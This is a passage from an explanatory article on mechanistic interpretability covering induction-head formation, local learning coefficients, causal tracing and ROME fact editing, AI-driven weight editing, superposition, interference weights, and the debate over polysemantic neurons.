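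Researchers have made some progress on predicting when induction heads will form during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) derives tight bounds on the time an induction head needs to emerge, based on the length of the text. The proof assumes that training changes only three quantities, which stand in for all the weights, whereas training a language model changes all of its weights at once.

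### Counting the free directions

The methods described so far require someone to know which mechanism to look for. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, offers a more general signal. It applies to models, like the six-weight network, in which many different weight settings give the same function. The theory's central quantity, the local learning coefficient (LLC), measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. The LLC is lower when the weights can move in more directions without changing the loss.

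Precisely, it describes how fast the set of good nearby weights shrinks as the standard gets stricter. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, apart from a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. If the loss above its minimum is w² for a single weight w, the good values run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is ½. If it is w⁴, the bottom of the valley is flatter and λ is ¼, and if w has no effect, λ is 0. With two weights and a loss of (u + v)², a rise in u can cancel a fall in v, so λ is ½ instead of the 1 that two separately constrained weights would give.

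Nobody can calculate this volume for a transformer, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. Starting from the trained weights w*, they take many small noisy steps that favour low loss and stay nearby, and compute

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

where n is the number of data samples and β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

The theory also suggests why learning should come in stages. Bayesian learning weighs every possible weight setting by its fit to the data, and for n examples it favours the region with the lowest value of roughly n · loss + λ · ln n. Suppose one solution has a loss of 1.0 and a λ of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.9 and a λ of 30. Bayesian learning favours the simpler solution with 1,000 examples, when the totals are 1,069 and 1,107, but the more complex one with 2,000 examples, when they are 2,076 and 2,028. However,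 neural networks train by gradient steps, and how far the Bayesian result applies to them is unsettled.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into five stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off, and only then looked for what had changed. By step 900 the model had learned which tokens commonly follow which, and by step 6,500 it had learned common phrases of three or four tokens. Previous-token heads began to form between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and induction heads between steps 8,500 and 17,000, together with in-context learning. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

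During the second stage, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began reading from and writing to a shared part of the residual stream, before this showed in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. The addition network's circuit also formed early, but in the induction case the stages could be identified from the local learning coefficient (LLC) without knowing the circuit in advance.

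Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal link to future work, despite the word "drives" in their title. They also found that the LLC fell while the previous-token heads were forming, although in the theory's standard examples it rises as the loss falls. They call a full account of such stages an open problem.

Researchers can also estimate the LLC for a single head by varying only that head's weights. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) did this in the same kind of two-layer model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. The heads' curves started out alike, then separated by type. Heads that memorised many phrases ended with higher values than heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction. Two induction heads had almost the same value on general text, but one had a much higher value on code. Ablating that head did the most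 harm to predictions in text full of punctuation and special characters, which supports this difference. Nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, though, so the researchers trust the order of their estimates more than the values.

### A test in a larger model

In late 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun ran a more demanding test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, using Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 public training snapshots. They used ablation and similar methods to identify a circuit of 26 heads and MLP layers for closing nested brackets. Then they checked whether the geometry of the loss indicated the same parts at the same points in training.

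The usual sampling method moved weights by several times their own size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained weights. Ji and colleagues restricted their measurements to weight changes that left the predictions nearly intact. Within that range, the measurements depended almost entirely on the loss's ordinary curvature, which older methods can also measure.

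They calculated the total curvature for each of the model's 144 heads and MLP layers. Between neighbouring snapshots, changes in a part's total curvature correlated with changes in the effect of ablating that part, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each part's own ablation effect with the median effect across the model, so total curvature mostly followed a trend that all parts shared.

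A count of the constrained directions, which is closer to the idea of the LLC, was more specific to each part. It correlated with the ablation effects at 0.47 for the 118 parts outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for the 26 parts inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a part of the circuit becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions the loss already constrains, which leaves the count unchanged. Redundancy was also a problem, because the first layer's eight heads can compensate for one another. Their summed curvature correlated with the effects of removing them one at a time (0.71) but not with the effect of removing them all (0.03).

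At the end of training, a sampling-based LLC estimate ranked the 144 parts in much the same order as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit.

Most other evidence for the LLC is retrospective. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have matched changes in the LLC to known events once training was over, but nobody has yet used it to predict a transition. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives the prediction that reinforcement learning should move in stages from simple strategies that earn little reward to complex ones that earn more. This prediction covers the order of the stages, but not when each will occur or which heads will change.

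## How MLP weights store and recall facts

In the sentence about Mary and John, attention heads only had to copy the answer from the text. But a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" must get the answer from its weights, because it isn't in the prompt. Researchers have looked for facts like this mainly in the MLP layers.

### A layer as a memory

Geva and colleagues pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that an MLP layer has almost the same formula as a key–value memory, which stores pairs of vectors. Such a memory compares an input with every key and returns a mixture of the values, with more weight on those whose keys match well. In an MLP layer, each neuron's incoming weights are a key k_i and its outgoing weights are the matching value v_i:

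MLP(x) = Σ_i g(x · k_i) · v_i

Here g(x · k_i) is the neuron's activation, and the keys and values are different from those of attention heads. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at the last position, and its value vector has a dot product of 1.5 with the unembedding weights for "Paris". Ignoring normalisation, the neuron adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the logit of "Paris".

The formulas differ only in that a key–value memory applies softmax, which makes the weights on its values add up to 1. Without softmax, an MLP layer can have many neurons contributing strongly at once, or hardly any.

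Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key captures one or more patterns in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow. The formula can't establish this, because it also holds for a layer with random weights. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents key-value memory as one interpretation of the layer.

### From "Tower" to "Paris"

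To find out where a model recalls a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing. It runs the model on a prompt three times. The first run is normal, and the researchers record all the activations. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model loses track of which building the prompt is about. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers put one recorded vector back at a single position and layer. The effect of that vector is

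P(answer, with noise and the vector restored) − P(answer, with noise)

They applied this to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, restoring the MLP layers' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

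Meng and colleagues inferred a route by which a model would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in". Attention would bring information about "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower", the last token of the name. The middle MLP layers there would respond to the complete name and add properties of the tower to the stream. Attention heads in higher layers would then copy the relevant property to the position of "in", where the unembedding would turn it into a high logit for "Paris". Because a transformer's earlier positions can't receive information from later ones, the layers at "Tower" have no information about which property will be needed. They would have to supply the city along with the tower's other learned properties.

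A further test supports the role of the MLP layers. The researchers restored a vector at the subject's last token but held the later MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so their effect had depended on the MLP layers above them. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead caused no similar loss.

### Writing in a false fact

If the middle layers work as a memory, it should be possible to write a new entry. Meng and colleagues' method for this, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only the outgoing weights of one MLP layer. Unlike Geva's keys, each ROME key is the full list of activations across the layer's neurons, so a fact is spread over the outgoing weights of many neurons.

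To change the model's stored location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME first computes the key k\* for "Space Needle". It runs the model on the name preceded by each of 50 short random texts and averages the neurons' activations at the name's last token. It then searches for a value v\*, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. It uses gradients to adjust v\* and leaves the weights unchanged.

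The last step is a formula:

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

W holds the old outgoing weights, with one column per neuron, and Ŵ holds the new ones. The vector v\* − Wk\* is the output the editor wants minus the layer's current output. The matrix C measures how active each neuron is, and how strongly pairs of neurons are active together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. The edit is "rank-one" because it adds a different multiple of the same vector, Λ, to each neuron's outgoing weights.

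A layer with two neurons shows what C does. Suppose both neurons have an activation of 1 for the Space Needle, but the second is much more active in other text, so that C has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* is (1, 1/9), and the divisor in Λ is 10/9. The first neuron's outgoing weights change by 0.9 of the gap and the second's by 0.1, which add up to the whole gap for the Space Needle. For another building that activates only the second neuron, with an activation of 1, the output shifts by a tenth of the gap, compared with half without C.

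Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own collection of false statements. In the table, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one, for the original wording and for paraphrases. The last column covers similar subjects that the edit should leave alone, and gives the share for which the true answer still has the higher probability. The results are for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL:

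| Method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

The knowledge-neurons method selects individual neurons that seem to hold a fact and edits their outgoing weights. The method performed poorly, which suggests that the few neurons it selects are not enough to control a fact.

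One of the edits changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had mistakenly done before the edit. When two rival methods were used to edit Curie's field, the model also described Millikan as a medical scientist.

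### What an edit leaves undone

Nobody had inserted the claim about the vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will guess plausible new facts that are likely to be false. Fifteen volunteers also compared text generated after ROME edits with text generated after limited fine-tuning. They tended to find the ROME text more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent.

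Edits also don't carry over to statements that follow from them. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The three scores in the table don't measure such consequences, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris could do well on all of them without placing it in France.

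ROME changes one fact at a time and was intended as a tool for studying memory. The same researchers developed its successor, MEMIT, to make many edits at once.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME's edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the largest effects. This seemed to confirm causal tracing, but the comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing effects with edit success for each fact separately.

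The paper "Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on 652 facts that it recalled correctly. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits. Some appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits at layer 6 should have worked better for the facts that tracing located there. But the correlation between edit success and the tracing effect at layer 6 was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero.

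The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. These figures need care because the average edit achieved more than 96% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from that one layer, and there is little left for tracing to predict at the others. Still, the fact that edits succeed at almost every layer tested counts against the idea that a fact has one location that an editor must find.

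Hase and colleagues looked for versions of the editing task in which tracing would help more. In the version closest to what tracing measures, the edit makes the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing slightly predicted the success of these edits, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

The residual stream helps explain this result. All layers add to the same vector, so an edit in one layer can add enough of "Paris" to outweigh whatever the others contribute about Seattle. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can supply an answer, but not that it supplied the original one. Researchers need to check that the same edit fails elsewhere before treating it as evidence that they have found a mechanism.

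Tracing could also be wrong about where facts are stored. It usually restores several neighbouring layers together, five in most of Hase's tests, so it identifies a range of layers rather than a single layer. It also measures how much information about the answer a vector carries when the subject is noisy, and the weights may store the fact elsewhere.

### Language models as editors

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with 24 layers, by editing its weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a blog post from their laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the work. Qwen tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. In an initial test, 85 of its 96 answers reached the 32,768-token limit, according to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a report by the Chinese news outlet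 IT之家.

Astra could read and change the weights through Python and had practice problems to work with, but it could not use gradients or a training loop. It could also run the model up to 50 times. It identified a direction in the residual stream that was associated with repetition, which the MLP layers 15 and 19 were writing, and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The results were large:

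| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 maths problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths in words) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Maths answers cut off at the limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The last row suggests that Qwen could already solve many of these problems and that the loops had kept it from finishing. Takehi and colleagues also tried Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Astra raised its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

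This is good evidence that the edit reduced looping, but Hase's result applies to Astra as well. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) raises the objection that an editor that can test its changes may find a good one by trial and error. The title of *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Anthropic's Claude, also suggests that more than one set of weights will work.

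Tests of reading weights avoid this problem when the model can't try anything out. Given 17,253 weights and no tools, Astra correctly named the video game that a network had learned to play. But the prompt told Astra what each input channel stood for, and the first layer's weights corresponded directly to squares on the game's grid. Astra could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter its user), but it could when it was shown their attention patterns. In *Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Andreas Maier credits the researchers with releasing their complete logs and sorts the post's eight experiments by strength. Some rest on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

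AI systems did less well with language models in a broader test. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several systems, including Claude Opus 5.5, on 42 tasks that involved reading and changing weights, and tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 38 of them. The best systems could read small networks and write working game-playing ones without running them. They could not yet repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Fazl Barez of Oxford University told Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that he suspects Astra's skill comes from training on accounts of earlier experiments by people.

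Some of these edits look much like new entries in Geva's memory. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) asked four AI systems to build a task into a weaker model's weights, so that it would no longer need examples in the prompt. In most runs, the AI systems measured how the examples shifted the residual stream at the last token and wrote that shift into the weights. The sparsest edits used MLP neurons that had been almost inactive, setting their incoming weights to respond to the prompt's format and their outgoing weights to add the shift. The edited models were about as accurate as models that saw the examples or trained on them, but did worse when the wording changed, as one would expect from a key that matches a format.

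A model can also edit its own weights, though the gains so far are modest. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights changed some of them. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight sessions it submitted three edits, the best of which raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves.

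## Why a single weight says little: superposition and interference

To change the model's answer about where the Space Needle is, ROME had to alter the outgoing weights of many neurons, which are also active in text about other things. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. If this is right, a typical weight serves many features at once, and reading it alone would reveal little even without the symmetries of the six-weight network.

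### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, looked for this effect in networks small enough to draw. The input x is a list of feature values, each of which is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A weight matrix W compresses x into a shorter list h, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

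Training adjusts W and the biases b to bring x′ close to x. Each column of W is one feature's direction in the compressed space, and each entry of WᵀW is the dot product, or overlap, of two directions. Ideally, every feature would have an overlap of 1 with itself and 0 with the rest, but two dimensions allow only two directions at right angles.

With five features, two dimensions and each feature active 5% of the time, the best trained networks arranged the directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others 144° apart. If all have length 1, the overlaps are cos 72° = 0.309 and cos 144° = −0.809. When only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, WᵀWx is therefore

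(1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309)

The four false readings are called interference. ReLU removes the negative ones. A bias of −0.309 would remove the positive ones, but it would also lower the correct reading to 0.691. Longer directions can make up for this. With a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, feature 1 comes out as exactly 1 and the others as 0. Weaker inputs still come out too low: a value of 0.5 becomes 0.276, and anything below 0.309 becomes 0. The trained networks ended up with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer directions.

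The larger errors arise when two features are active together. With the same lengths and bias, the outputs are:

| Active features (value 1) | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.447, 1.447, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.447, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, both active features vanish and the inactive feature between them appears.

### When sharing pays

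Whether a network gains from sharing depends on how often such collisions happen. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains a calculation of this for two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. A network that stores only one feature has an average squared error of p. A network that stores them in opposite directions, as 1 and −1, fails only when both are active, because they cancel and it misses both. Its average squared error is therefore 2p². Sharing is better whenever p is below ½, and at p = 0.05 it cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

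The same calculation for the pentagon above gives an error of about 0.03 at p = 0.05, compared with 0.15 for a network that stores two features and ignores three. At p = ½, both errors are about 1.5.

The trained networks followed this pattern. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it kept all five. Networks without the ReLU never used superposition, however rare the features were, because nothing removed the interference. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the regular shapes are partly specific to their toy model, but they expect superposition to occur in real networks.

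Larger networks have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Computing new features is more demanding than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit for networks with a fixed number of layers, m neurons per layer and fixed weight precision. If such a design must be able to compute any function in a certain family of logical tasks, the number of outputs can't grow faster than about m²/log m. An m × m matrix has m² weights, so the number of weights sets this limit, rather than the number of available directions.

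### Neurons that serve several features

The pentagon's two dimensions aren't neurons, because no nonlinear function acts on them separately. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. The six-weight network's method needs two neurons per feature, so 40 would be enough for only 20 features. Each neuron represented a single feature when many features were active at once, but neurons served several features when few were active, so in that case the network was also computing in superposition.

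Many of these neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. A researcher who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would see one clear meaning and miss the weaker activations, which would seem mixed. Earlier researchers had reported the same pattern in language models.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If a network stores two features at right angles to each other but rotates them by 45° relative to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Training can also begin with several features on one neuron and leave them there even when other neurons are free. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model, and the dispute of late 2026 is partly about whether superposition was the right explanation for polysemantic neurons.

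### From features to weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the toy model can also be read as a circuit, in which WᵀW gives the strength of the connection from each input feature to each output feature. The task needs only five connections, one from each feature to itself. The pentagon has 25, and the other 20 exist only because the feature directions overlap.

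Researchers call a connection of this kind a virtual weight. They can calculate it by following one feature's direction through the weight matrices to another's, though it isn't stored anywhere in the network. Under superposition, a virtual weight can combine a useful effect with interference. This interference remains even when researchers find the correct features, because the features still pass through the same low-dimensional space.

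Ignoring small virtual weights doesn't solve the problem either. In the pentagon, the interference of −0.809 is nearly as strong as the useful connections of 1. Olah and colleagues tested a harder case with 128 features in 16 dimensions and random connections for the network to reproduce. The useful and interfering virtual weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. In a simpler toy model, they compared two networks trained from different random starting weights. The useful connections were clearly positive in both, but the interference in one was unrelated to that in the other. The researchers ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary and low-confidence.

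A more direct test is to remove a connection and measure the loss. If the loss stays the same or falls, the connection is an interference weight. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested this kind of toy model using a method that learns which connections to keep, and the network performed better with some connections removed than it did intact.

Interference weights can still affect behaviour. Elhage and colleagues tested toy models with input changes designed to do harm, each no larger than a tenth of the input's average size. These changes became more than three times as damaging once superposition had formed. Such a change can activate many features slightly, so that their interference with one important feature adds up. Researchers do not know how far this explains similar attacks on real networks.

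### A tiny language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) were the first to demonstrate an interference weight in a trained transformer, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and 2.9 million weights, and they trained it on about 98 million tokens of English and code. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so the tokens' directions must overlap.

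The researchers replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a second network that imitates the layer using 4,096 sparsely active features. They kept the transcoder's errors as a separate correction, so the outputs were unchanged. Then they multiplied the matrices along every path between tokens, positions, features and logits. This produced 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times as many as the model's own weights. Each original weight therefore affects many virtual ones. For instance, changing one of the 256 numbers in the embedding of the token "IN" alters that token's connections to all 4,096 logits.

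When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", the last input token is "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to a logit is for "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make predictions worse. The attention heads' combined output gives "ely" the highest score, and the MLP layer's output gives "ATION" the highest. The model still predicts "E" because every path gives it a fairly high score.

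Turner and colleagues used two measures to sort the virtual weights. Effectiveness estimates how much the output probabilities would change without a given virtual weight. For a virtual weight w that leads to a logit, it is

½ · w² · average of s² · p(1 − p)

where s is the activation at the start of the connection and p is the probability of the token at its end. Suppose a token has a virtual weight of 2 to a logit whose token has a probability of 0.00001 whenever the connection is active. Its effectiveness on those occasions is about 0.00002. A virtual weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.02, a thousand times more, despite being a quarter of the size. These numbers are invented, but the connection from "IN" to "utions" really was about a thousand times less effective than the best ones from "IN".

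Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when researchers remove the virtual weight, so a negative value means the weight raises the loss on average. It is a more direct measure than effectiveness, but most virtual weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so a reliable average requires a lot of text. The researchers calculated effectiveness for every virtual weight and helpfulness mainly for samples of them.

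Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness put "T" first and "E" second, and the other top entries were also plausible capitalised continuations. Elsewhere in the model, size was sometimes a good guide. A feature for Chinese text had its largest virtual weights to pieces of Chinese characters, and these were helpful. But a feature for the ends of French words had its largest virtual weights to Arabic script, and these were harmful or had little effect. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list but left other harmful connections near the top.

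Even a helpful virtual weight can be misleading on its own. For example, one feature is active mainly on line breaks in code, yet its direct connection from the line-break token is weak, and its strongest negative connections come from other whitespace tokens. Its largest positive connections come from positions in the text, but input about position arriving through attention almost cancels them. Attention to earlier code activates the feature. The negative connections stop it from responding to the other whitespace tokens, which receive similar input from attention.

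### How much is interference?

Across the model, the most effective virtual weights were almost all helpful. In each of the six groups of connections the researchers examined, the most effective helpful weight in their sample was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

The least effective ones were easy to remove. The intact model had a loss of 3.38 on new text, compared with 8.32 for guessing all tokens with equal probability. Keeping only the most effective virtual weights raised the loss as follows:

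| Share kept | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

With only 1% left, roughly as many as the original model has weights, performance was much worse.

This is a limited success, because it still leaves 50 million connections for a one-layer model, which is far too many to read. A better measure may not help much, because 47.6% of a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights had positive average helpfulness. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights. The estimate also comes from removing weights one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same computation might need fewer connections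 between better-chosen units, such as parts of speech.

Their definition also counts every useless or harmful connection as interference, whatever caused it. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have weakened some of these connections. The "utions" example is more convincing than the totals, because its connection runs directly from a token to a logit and doesn't depend on how well the transcoder found the features.

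### Larger models

The theory predicts that large virtual weights in any network with superposition may be irrelevant or harmful, so researchers need to check them against real text. Observations from larger models are consistent with this prediction but don't confirm it. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. The company's researchers suggested that these were interference weights, but they had no further evidence.

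In the toy model, the pentagon's features are active independently of each other, but in language some properties usually occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that networks can then arrange features so that interference reinforces the correct reading. For example, if "snow" and "skiing" often appear in the same texts, some overlap between their features could improve predictions, and removing it as noise would make them worse.

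Testing this in a large model is difficult because nobody has a complete list of its features and the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features. With 10 million features, there are 100 trillion possible pairs, too many to remove one by one. Olah and colleagues say this problem was their main reason for tracing a model's computation on one prompt at a time instead of trying to read all its connections at once.

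## Whether individual neurons can be read after all

The best-known polysemantic neuron, 4e:55, belongs to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google introduced in 2014. The neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, researchers including Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata presented it as a clear example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. Six years later, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the same neuron has a single meaning, and that most neurons in current language models do too.

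People in the dispute that followed have often answered different questions. Some ask whether a neuron has a single meaning, others ask whether a written description of that meaning predicts when the neuron will be active, and others ask whether knowing what many neurons mean explains what a model does. For example, a neuron could have one clear meaning and still do little to explain an answer that depends on thousands of other neurons.

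### A V shape

The usual way to look for a shared meaning is to see what else activates the neuron. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, gives "sleekness" as an example of a possible shared meaning. If the neuron detected sleek things, images generated to activate it strongly should also include snakes or ferrets. According to the explainer, researchers ran such experiments on neurons like this one and found only cats and cars.

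Cammarata had seen the neuron's images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might show. His answer was a V shape, which appears in the pointed face of a cat and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

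These extra cases matter because anyone can think of a common property after seeing a set of images. If the property is real, it should also fit images that weren't used to find it, and this one seems to. The older experiments may not actually conflict with this finding, since images of cats and cars also contain V shapes that nobody was looking for.

On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. "V shape" may therefore be an incomplete description. A stricter test would check whether cats and cars activate the neuron more than other V shapes of the same size and contrast.

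Cammarata also disputes that superposition explains such neurons. The evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 was a circuit that Olah and Cammarata found in 2019, in which a car feature in one layer spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. They thought the network was storing the car among the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. The circuit was the only one of its kind he saw, and he knows of no second published example.

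If he is right, InceptionV1 is no longer good evidence for superposition. Other networks still provide evidence for it, including the tiny language model whose connection from "IN" to "utions" could only hurt its performance.

### How neurons grow

Cammarata attributes most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that already responds to one thing begins to respond to something related, and then to something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its first and last meanings were unrelated.

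If superposition were the reason several things share a neuron, many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so the particular combination would reveal almost nothing. Under recursive generalization, the combination shows which things the network treats as similar.

In one large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture of unrelated text, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

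Such explanations are hard to trust because a long enough chain can connect almost any two things. Watching a neuron during training is a better test, because if the explanation is right, "diy" should appear after "iy" and before "do it yourself". Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow and the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, though the essay describes this only informally.

His experiments on InceptionV1 are more informative. Researchers found almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural features designed to help deep layers learn. He finds 99% to 100% of the new version's last-layer neurons easy to interpret. The judgement is his own, but he has put the network online for others to examine.

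He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Cammarata reports that neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have had neurons that respond to the strangest mixtures of features. The toy models of superposition couldn't have shown neurons covering broader categories, because their features were independent random numbers and no broader category could stand for several of them.

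### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most quoted figure for language models is that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function. Many readers compared it with a result from 2023, when a team at OpenAI that included Cammarata tried to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically. The team gave GPT-4 some texts that activated a neuron, along with the activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other texts, and the team scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real values. By the team's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

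A low score could mean that the neuron had no simple meaning, or that GPT-4 had missed the meaning or guessed badly from a good description. The 1.7% figure therefore partly reflected how well GPT-4 did these tasks. In another study from 2023, a human rater scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

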